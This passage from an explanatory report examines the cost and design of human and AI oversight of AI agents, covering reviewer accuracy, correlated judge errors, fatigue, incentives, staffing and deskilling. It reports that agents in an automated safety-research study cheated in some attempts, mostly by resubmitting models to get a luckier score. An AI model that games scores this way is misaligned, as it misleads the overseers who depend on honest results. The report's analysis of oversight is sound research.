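4. The insurer runs the reviewer on reference claims to measure its detection rate and how often it rejects sound work.

Shen and colleagues measured how well a reviewing model does in a similar arrangement, but without a person at the end. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed the same 90 code changes at low, medium and high effort. They could read the code and run their own tests, but could not access the internet or see the official fix. All 90 changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong.

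The reviewers accepted fewer wrong changes at higher effort. Between low and high effort, the share accepted fell from 67% to 45% for Opus, the largest model, and from 78% to 51% for Haiku, the smallest. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers wrongly rejected 27 of 315 correct changes, or about 8.6%. An Opus review cost about nine cents on average, so price is hardly an obstacle.

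These figures give a rough idea of what a person would gain. Shen and colleagues count about 16.7% of passing changes in this software project as wrong. Of 1,000 such changes, Opus at high effort would correctly reject 92 of the 167 wrong ones. If it also wrongly rejected 8.6% of the rest, or 71 changes, a person would have 163 changes to read instead of 1,000, and more than half of those would be wrong. But Opus would accept the other 75 wrong changes, so about 9% of the accepted work would be defective. The person would have a chance of seeing these only through the random sample in the third step.

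Reviewers do better on some kinds of error. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code for security flaws and recognised 70 of 89 vulnerable programs. The test included no safe programs, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 89 out of 89. Shen and colleagues used only mistakes that had already escaped one set of tests, so their detection rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday work. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses AI reviewers in this way.

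### AI that improves other AI

Chen and colleagues tested a more ambitious form of automation. They asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

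Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. AI monitors checked the code against the rules and the paper. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored that model on safety tests and general ability. The agent used the score to choose its next attempt.

The agents reduced all ten behaviours. In each case, the best method also beat the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen. According to Anthropic, which helped run the research, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers.

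The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards because some scores are high by luck. Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

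The study also depended on the longer-lasting parts of an oversight function. The operating system kept the unseen test out of the agents' reach, and each method's written description was fixed before anyone saw its result. A later search of the logs found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best involved cheating.

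All ten behaviours already had public tests, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise. They fear that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that both people and agents miss. An agent can raise a test score repeatedly and still have no reason to improve an important behaviour that the test omits.

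### Shared blind spots

A second AI reviewer helps most when it catches what the other misses. If each of two reviewers misses a fraction *m* of defects and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ·m*(1 − *m*)

If each reviewer misses 30% of defects and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 9% of defects. If the correlation is 0.56, both miss about 21%. The second reviewer then catches less than half as many of the defects the first one missed as the insurer might expect.

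That correlation comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

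On this measure, the three leading judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges based on smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5. The measure describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Insurance claims may produce a different correlation, so the insurer would have to measure its own.

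Better models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have given the same answers, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader.

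Changing the kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialised decision models and language models were correlated too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written clinical text containing errors that neither model can recognise.

Two systems can also fail together because they misunderstand the task in the same way. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that misreads a specification and then writes tests that confirm its misreading. A separate checker can inherit the mistake by reading the first agent's code or explanation, so the insurer's reviewer should start from the claim file.

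*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review catches more errors when a different model does it. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company offered no advantage. Song worked alone, and the records of his same-model reviews lack the raw output, so his result needs independent confirmation.

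Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and shared mistakes before relying on their agreement. They also found that a more diverse group of judges is not always more accurate. A mixture of 11 leading and smaller judges contained far more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three. The insurer can therefore also use its reference claims to test its AI reviewers, which need testing as much as agents do.

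### When a person makes the result better

Adding a person doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Many of those experiments used older systems, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer can start to make results worse as the model improves.

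A person can still correct a specific weakness in a strong system. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues on models trained to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than unaided people, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model made fewer false reports than the model did alone.

Chen and colleagues more recently studied people who steer AI research rather than check it. They gave 30 runs of their automated researchers a starting idea from an experienced person and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups performed about equally well. People may add more on tasks that have no automatic check on success. For example, Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

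The insurer can test this by giving the same reference claims to its human reviewers alone, to the AI reviewer alone and to both together. If the human reviewers improve decisions about credibility but make the arithmetic worse, they should stop correcting the arithmetic. The test is worth repeating after each upgrade because the model will have changed.

### One person, many cars

Remote assistance for driverless cars is an example of human oversight in which each person oversees many machines. On 17 February 2026, Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, reported having about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. It provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides for each hour a staff member was on duty.

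To keep 70 people on duty around the clock, a company needs about 290 people working 40 hours a week, plus more to cover holidays and training.

According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required far more people per vehicle than Waymo uses, roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened that rule. The Chinese ratio was a legal minimum that partly reflected worries about taxi drivers' jobs, and Waymo's is one company's staffing on one date. Together they suggest how far the number of vehicles per person can rise, but they don't show how quickly better driving software raises it.

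Futurism quotes Waymo's explanation that its remaining staff answer requests from the vehicle's software, which can accept or reject their advice. They do not drive the cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a specially trained American team that responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing. Much of this work relies on incident procedures and knowledge of the road, which a software update does not make obsolete.

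The standards for remote assistants may rise as the number of assistants per vehicle falls. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven self-driving vehicle companies, argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much more rigorous remote assistance than one with a human backup. Waymo requires its remote assistants to hold driving licences and pass background checks, drug tests and tests of spatial recognition.

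An insurer could copy this arrangement and let its AI agents refer difficult claims to a small team. The team would still need time to check other claims, because an agent that asks for help only when it recognises a problem will not refer the claims on which it is confidently wrong.

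## What does it cost to staff human oversight?

What the insurer spends on reviewers' pay depends on how many of them it needs. Four numbers give a first estimate:

reviewers = outputs × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Suppose the agents propose 600 payments a day, reviewers check a quarter of them, and each check takes 20 minutes. After meetings, breaks and training, a reviewer has about 300 minutes a day for checks. The insurer then needs 600 × 0.25 × 20 ÷ 300 = 10 reviewers. At $20 a check, as in the earlier examples, 150 checks cost $3,000 a day, or $660,000 over 220 working days.

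If the agents' output doubles, the insurer has to hire ten more people, check a smaller share of the output or spend less time on each check. Longer tasks would raise the cost further.

| Case | Payments a day | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Reviewers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 25% | 20 | 10 | $660,000 |
| Output doubles, same checking | 1,200 | 25% | 20 | 20 | $1,320,000 |
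| Output doubles, smaller share | 1,200 | 12.5% | 20 | 10 | $660,000 |
| Output doubles, quicker checks | 1,200 | 25% | 10 | 10 | $660,000 |
| Output doubles, checks take twice as long | 1,200 | 25% | 40 | 40 | $2,640,000 |

Checking a smaller share of claims does little harm if the insurer skips only those where a review costs more than it saves. Quicker checks do no harm if a better log means reviewers don't have to search for the policy clause, but they do harm if reviewers are reading less. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it counts reviews whether or not they catch anything.

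Ten reviewers is also a minimum. Claims arrive unevenly, so a team with no spare time falls behind on busy days and struggles to catch up. If a fifth of the team also leaves each year and each replacement takes six months to recruit and train, one post in ten is empty on average, so the insurer should budget for about 11 posts.

### What one company did when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main version.

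The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of AI's contribution is uncertain. The main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46.

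The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers, which went from reviewing about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

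These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, or 1.7 times, slightly more than the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. Still, visible review work grew roughly in line with headcount, as the staffing formula predicts for a team with no spare time.

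### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly. He and colleagues regard the fall in reverts as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This seems right, because developers would have had to undo more changes if reviewers had begun to let through many that broke the product.

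The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer who approves everything unread also produces a high merge rate. The revert rate is a better measure, but it misses unnoticed defects, defects that developers fix with a new patch, and code that works but is hard to maintain. The total number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays steady. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, which is less than the growth in pull requests.

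Even a perfect count of escaped defects would not show whether reviewers were still catching errors. If 5% of outputs are defective and reviewers catch 70% of the defects, 1.5% of outputs are defective after review. If a better model makes errors in only 2% of outputs and reviewers catch 25% of them, the result is again 1.5%. The insurer's rate of escaped defects would stay the same while its reviewers' detection rate fell by almost two-thirds. It would discover the problem only when the agents started handling a new kind of claim and made more mistakes.

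The company was also an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on its developers' AI budgets and had many new code repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used a broader sample of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", a group with strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

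AI-written work may also take longer to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones did not need more rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. Neither elapsed time nor the number of rounds measures minutes of work, so the insurer can't put either figure into the formula. But it shouldn't assume that an agent's claims will be quicker to check than a colleague's.

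An organization also can't judge its reviewers by how busy or confident they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

### When extra reviews make oversight worse

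Many agents pause for human approval before risky actions. If a reviewer tires as requests accumulate, sending more of them can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. Software rules and a language model scored each action for risk. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. After *n* reviews, the reviewer's reliability was

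*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability reaches 20% at the 65th. A reviewer who judged all 125 actions would be 20% reliable for the last 60.

A lower threshold means that fewer dangerous actions run unchecked, but it also tires the reviewer. In the simulation, the best compromise was always to send fewer than all the actions:

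| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which isn't based on measurements of people. The simulated reviewer never rests, and Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and decided alone which were dangerous. When three language models played reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately on the answers. The insurer therefore can't use the table to work out how many claims a person can review in a day.

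The mechanism is plausible, though. Checking a harmless claim uses attention that the reviewer may need for a suspicious one an hour later, and the earlier value-of-review formula doesn't account for this. Capacity mattered more than the threshold in this simulation. With *C* at 25, sending the best share to review instead of everything reduced the dangerous actions let through by 15 percentage points. Doubling *C* to 50 reduced them by a further 20 points.

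*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. At 20 minutes a check, the insurer's limit would be 15 claims per reviewer per day. If the agents suddenly proposed twice as many payments, some customers would wait longer, and managers would see from the queue that they had too few reviewers before the shortage led to missed errors.

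### Why attention costs more as errors become rarer

Even a rested reviewer may have little reason to read carefully. Suppose the insurer can't observe how closely a reviewer reads, so it pays a bonus *b* whenever the final payment is correct. The reviewer would need at least *e* in pay to make up for the effort of a careful check.

If the reviewer accepts the agent's proposal unread, the payment is correct with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the agent's defect rate. If the reviewer checks it, and catches and corrects a share *d* of defects, the probability rises to 1 − *p* + *p·d*. Checking therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by *p·d*, and is worth the effort only if *b·p·d* ≥ *e*, or

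*b* ≥ *e* / (*p·d*)

With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.7, the bonus has to be at least about 29 when 5% of proposals are defective and about 286 when 0.5% are. If a careful check costs the reviewer $20 of effort, the minimum bonuses are $571 and $5,714 per claim. The larger is more than the $2,000 the insurer loses on a typical defect, and almost all of the money would be wasted because 99.5% of the claims would have been correct without any check.

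Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a partly AI-generated summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they conclude that a rational organisation might delay adopting better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Predictable failures make the problem much smaller. If the agents' errors, which affect 5% of claims, all fell within one recognisable tenth of claims, half of that tenth would be defective. A bonus of about 3 would then be enough, and the insurer would have to offer it only on those claims. The Wharton summary similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

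The calculation assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Professional pride or fear of dismissal would reduce the bonus needed. It also assumes that the insurer can reward reviewers but not fine them. A fine of $5,714 for each missed defect would create the same incentive, and extra pay of about $9 per claim would cover the reviewer's expected fines. But few people would accept a job in which one mistake could cost them a month's pay.

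### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the difficulty extends beyond simple bonuses. If pay is a linear function of accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes, including rewards for overall accuracy, have the same problem if they depend only on whether outputs are correct. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the payment under these schemes grows at least in proportion to log(1/*p*).

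That second limit grows much more slowly as *p* falls. A drop from 5% to 0.5% raises 1/*p* tenfold but log(1/*p*) by only 77%. A clever scheme might therefore cost far less than a simple bonus, although the proof gives only a minimum cost and does not show how to reach it.

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy. The employer plants errors in a random fraction *ρ* of tasks, knows the right answers in advance, and pays a bonus only when the reviewer corrects a planted error. In the simple model above, checking now raises the expected bonus by *ρ·d·b*, so the condition becomes

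*b* ≥ *e* / (*ρ·d*)

If the insurer plants errors in 5% of claims, the bonus is again $571, but the insurer pays it on only the 3.5% of claims in which a reviewer catches a planted error. The bonus then costs an average of $20 a claim, however reliable the agents become.

In the full version, reviewers can choose any level of effort. They keep adding effort until the extra bonus they expect equals the extra cost:

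*ρ·μ*(*b*)·*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *e* is the level of effort, *q*(*e*) is the chance of correcting an error at that level, *c*(*e*) is the burden of that effort on the reviewer and *μ*(*b*) is how much the reviewer values the bonus. The model assumes that reviewers are rational, know all these quantities, catch every error at full effort and can't tell planted errors from real ones without doing the check.

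Yin and colleagues tested the method on data from a US post-election survey and from protein research, using a limited number of human labels to estimate an average or a ratio. For the same precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins. They simulated the reviewers in both tests and assumed how the reviewers would respond to pay. The results therefore support the statistical method but don't show that real people would check more carefully.

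The insurer could plant errors by altering correct proposals or by reusing past agent mistakes that adjusters have corrected. Past mistakes look more natural but go out of date when the model changes, so the insurer would have to add new ones regularly. Its software would also have to block any planted payment that a reviewer missed.

Planting errors would be worthwhile even without a bonus, because it also lets the insurer measure the detection rate, which it can't learn from revert rates. Adding planted errors equal to 5% of the insurer's 150 daily checks would take about half of one reviewer's day. After 20 working days the insurer would have 150 results, enough to estimate a detection rate of 70% to within about seven percentage points.

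### Reviewers who misjudge the AI

Good incentives are less useful if reviewers misjudge how often the agent fails. A reviewer who thinks 0.5% of proposals are defective, when the true figure is 5%, would expect a check to save the insurer $7 instead of $70, so skipping a $20 check would seem sensible.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyses this mistake mathematically. It assumes that workers have limited time and choose between putting more effort into each project and completing more projects. A larger AI model improves the combined result when workers judge the AI accurately, and improves it more slowly when they underrate it. When they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort that a larger model makes the result worse.

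As evidence of misjudgement, Qi and Wang cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had saved time. The experiment measured speed, so it is only indirect evidence of how people judge error rates. An insurer with reference data can correct such misjudgements cheaply by showing its reviewers how often the agents fail on each type of claim and updating the figures after every upgrade.

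Even when workers judge the AI correctly, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, stronger incentives can help the employer over one range and harm it over another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models the finance industry and finds that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so employers must pay more to make effort worthwhile. AI can therefore raise both the demand for these workers and the premium they earn. If the same happened to reviewers, waiting to hire them would become more expensive.

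### What happens when human control costs more

Employers may respond to higher costs by using less oversight. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) simulated a project that could switch between an autonomous AI and a person who directed the work with AI help. Each incident temporarily made further incidents more likely, and the person's checks weakened this effect. A program learned by trial and error when to switch control and how much the person should check, balancing the project's quality and risk against the cost.

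In simulated runs, raising the fixed cost of human control by two-thirds, from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, cut the time under human control by more than four-fifths. The share of time fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began with the AI in charge, and from 99.6% to 19.1% in runs that began with the person in charge. Incidents increased and the project's final quality fell, even though the simulated person checked harder while in control.

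The extra incidents were consistent with the program's objective, because preventing them would have cost more than it saved. Yan and colleagues chose the costs and assumed that checking reduces later incidents, so the percentages do not predict what a real employer would do.

There is some evidence that real incidents cluster. In two collections of agent records, statistical models that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that did not, although the test data in one collection contained only 52 incidents. If the insurer's agents behave similarly, staffing for the average workload will leave it with too few reviewers in the days after an incident.

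### Budgets, pay and job postings

Published figures for AI spending can leave out the cost of overseeing the AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Those figures exclude the time people spent reviewing the code. An insurer that based its budget on them would leave out the cost that the staffing formula is meant to estimate.

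Demand for some oversight roles appears to be growing quickly. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times reports that postings for banking jobs involving "responsible AI" rose by almost 660% in a year, according to the hiring-data firm Draup. The column does not give the number of postings, so the rise could mean dozens of new postings or thousands. The label may also cover people who write policies rather than check outputs.

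The same column gives a rough idea of how many agents one person can manage. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises on the future of work, had heard people recommend that engineers run ten agents at once, but he has learnt to run no more than two or three himself. If the insurer planned for ten agents per person and its staff could manage only three, it would need more than three times as many people as planned. It also shouldn't count on paying their managers less, because everyone the columnist interviewed agreed that existing managers would keep their pay if agents replaced half their staff.

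Help Net Security's *The AI oversight paradox* describes a survey by Globalization Partners, which sells international hiring services. Most workers reported spending more time checking, editing and updating AI-assisted work, and only 23% of executives had total confidence in the accuracy of AI output. The article does not give the number of respondents or the amount of extra time spent. Globalization Partners also stands to gain if firms follow its advice to recruit across borders.

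The insurer can get better numbers for its budget from its payroll, its records of how long claims jobs take to fill and how often adjusters leave, and a timed trial. A trial of 100 reference claims at 20 minutes each would take one adjuster about seven working days. If the claims took 25 minutes on average, the insurer would need 12 or 13 reviewers instead of ten.

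## What does it cost to redeploy, shrink or rebuild an oversight team?

Suppose the insurer hires its ten reviewers, and a better model then halves the number of claims worth checking, leaving five reviewers with too little to do. Nobody knows how long this will last, because the insurer may soon give its agents harder claims. It can keep the five, move them to other work, or dismiss them and hire again if the need returns.

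Moving people to a new job means retraining them and losing output while they learn. It can also leave vacancies if their old department still needs them. An organization that dismisses people pays severance, and if it later rehires, it pays for recruitment and training and has too few reviewers for months.

A reviewer in the earlier budget costs $5,500 a month. We assume that severance is two months' pay and that recruiting and training a replacement costs six months' pay, so dismissing and replacing one reviewer costs $44,000. We also assume that a reviewer who moves to another job spends one unproductive month learning it and another after returning, and in between does work worth 80% of their pay.

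| Length of the fall in need | Keep an idle reviewer | Move the reviewer and bring them back | Dismiss and rehire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $16,500 | $12,100 | $44,000 |
| 9 months | $49,500 | $18,700 | $44,000 |
| 18 months | $99,000 | $28,600 | $44,000 |

For the first eight months, keeping even a completely idle reviewer costs less than replacing them. Moving the reviewer to other work costs less than dismissal for up to 32 months, but only if the insurer has other work worth doing. The table doesn't include any errors missed while replacements train.

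### Why it can pay to keep a team that loses money

The insurer doesn't know how long the fall in need will last. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) analyses the same problem for a firm that pays one sum to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. Dixit shows the firm should enter only when the price is well above its running costs, and leave only when the price is well below them. Between those two prices, it should keep doing what it is already doing.

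For the insurer, the "price" is the value of a year of checking. The team costs $660,000 a year to run, $330,000 to recruit and train, and $110,000 to dismiss. With a 10% interest rate and no uncertainty, the insurer should hire the team if its work is worth more than $693,000 a year, and dismiss it if that value falls below $649,000. The first threshold is the running cost plus $33,000, a year's interest on the hiring cost. The second is the running cost minus $11,000, a year's interest on the severance.

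Suppose the value of checking moves at random with a standard deviation of 30% a year and no trend. Under Dixit's equations, the insurer should then hire a team when that value rises to about $980,000 and dismiss it when the value falls to about $470,000. If the insurer dismissed the team as soon as the value fell to $640,000, it would save $20,000 a year but might soon have to spend $330,000 to rebuild the team. At a value of $600,000, an insurer that has a team should therefore keep it, while one with the same agents and claims but no team shouldn't hire one.

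Making it cheaper to leave and return narrows this range. If redeployment cut the combined cost by 75%, the range would shrink by only about 40%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the value of checking has no trend. If each new model lowers that value and the insurer has no harder claims to give its agents, the value probably won't recover, and the insurer should let people go sooner. Dixit's model also assumes that a firm that stays in business keeps its full ability to produce, but a team of reviewers may lose some of its ability because people who rarely check claims can get worse at it.

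### Companies that moved or cut staff

The best-documented recent redeployment moved staff into oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy starting in early April. Researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

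Anthropic's main loss was probably product work, which would come to 450 engineer-months if all 150 engineers were away for three months. But it didn't have to recruit 150 new people, and its engineers already knew its systems.

Anthropic did something similar at the end of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the extra time allows for staffing and technical changes, and that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models. Part of that cost came from technical security work,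 not from moving people.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again. Klarna kept the assistant, so it reversed only part of the change. The company had shrunk largely by not replacing people who left, which avoids severance but means the employer doesn't choose whose knowledge it loses.

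Job cuts can also hide a change in the skills an employer wants. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off at least 500 people from the team that labelled data and rated answers for its chatbot Grok. They were about a third of the team and mostly generalists. xAI said it would expand its specialist group tenfold. The insurer might similarly need fewer people to compare dates and invoices but more who understand liability. It should find out which of its five surplus reviewers could learn liability work before it pays to replace them.

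### Does the ability to work without AI fade?

A reviewer's fallback skill is the ability to notice that an AI has failed and to do the task without it. The skill grows with practice and fades with disuse. If it fades quickly, the insurer could keep all ten reviewers and still be unable to settle claims when its AI agents fail.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

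The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods might explain the fall. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that the study has a corrigendum and that later correspondence disputed its causal interpretation. The cause matters to an employer because practice can restore lost skill but may do little for a doctor who has become less careful.

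Experiments with learners give clearer evidence about causes, though they concern building a skill rather than keeping one. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no such loss. How people use AI therefore seems to matter as much as how often they use it.

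Skills also fade at different rates. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A claims reviewer's work is almost entirely thinking, so evidence that people retain physical skills well should give the insurer little reassurance.

### How much work people need to keep doing

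In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a worker's skill at doing tasks without AI as something the employer chooses to maintain or let decline. This skill, *s*, is the share of tasks the worker would complete correctly without help. The AI completes a share *α* of tasks correctly when it works, but with probability *π* it can't be used and the worker has to do the task alone. The employer chooses *h*, the share of work that the worker does by hand or reviews carefully.

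For a worker whose skill is below the AI's level, skill changes over one period by

Δ*s* = (*α* − *s*) × (1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*]

Here *φ* is the rate of learning and *γ* the rate of erosion. Work that passes through the worker builds skill, while work left to the AI erodes it. Skill stays constant when the expression in square brackets is zero, which gives

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

If learning and erosion are equally fast (*φ* = *γ*), the share of work that must pass through the worker, *h*, is 1/(1 + *π*), where *π* is the AI's failure rate. If the AI fails 30% of the time, the share is 77%. It rises to 91% at a 10% failure rate and 99% at a 1% failure rate, which would leave almost nothing for the AI to do alone. Bauer obtains similar shares from estimates for software development (75%) and radiology (92%).

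The required share rises as the AI improves, but the employer has less reason to pay for it. Involving a worker who is less accurate than the AI lowers output now, and the skill this preserves is useful only when the AI fails. Singh and colleagues show that an employer whose staff can't leave will involve people less if it expects future AI to fail less often. It should also involve its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful level.

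That pattern can reverse when workers are able to leave. Skilled workers value jobs in which they keep learning, because other employers will pay for what they learn. An employer that can't offer higher pay may therefore give its best people more of the work to attract and keep them. The insurer might lose good adjusters if all they do is approve payments, and it would then also have to pay for recruitment.

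The model assumes that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill however little they practise. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much practice they need, even though they are the reviewers best placed to correct the agents.

### Do people learn only from failures?

Bauer describes AI failures as "the only learning events", which is why the required share climbs so steeply. In Singh and colleagues' basic model, people learn most when an AI usually works but sometimes fails. But an adjuster can also learn from a claim the agent handled correctly, particularly by forming a view before comparing it with the agent's.

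Singh and colleagues also give a general version of the formula, in which *ℓ*(*π*) describes how learning depends on the failure rate:

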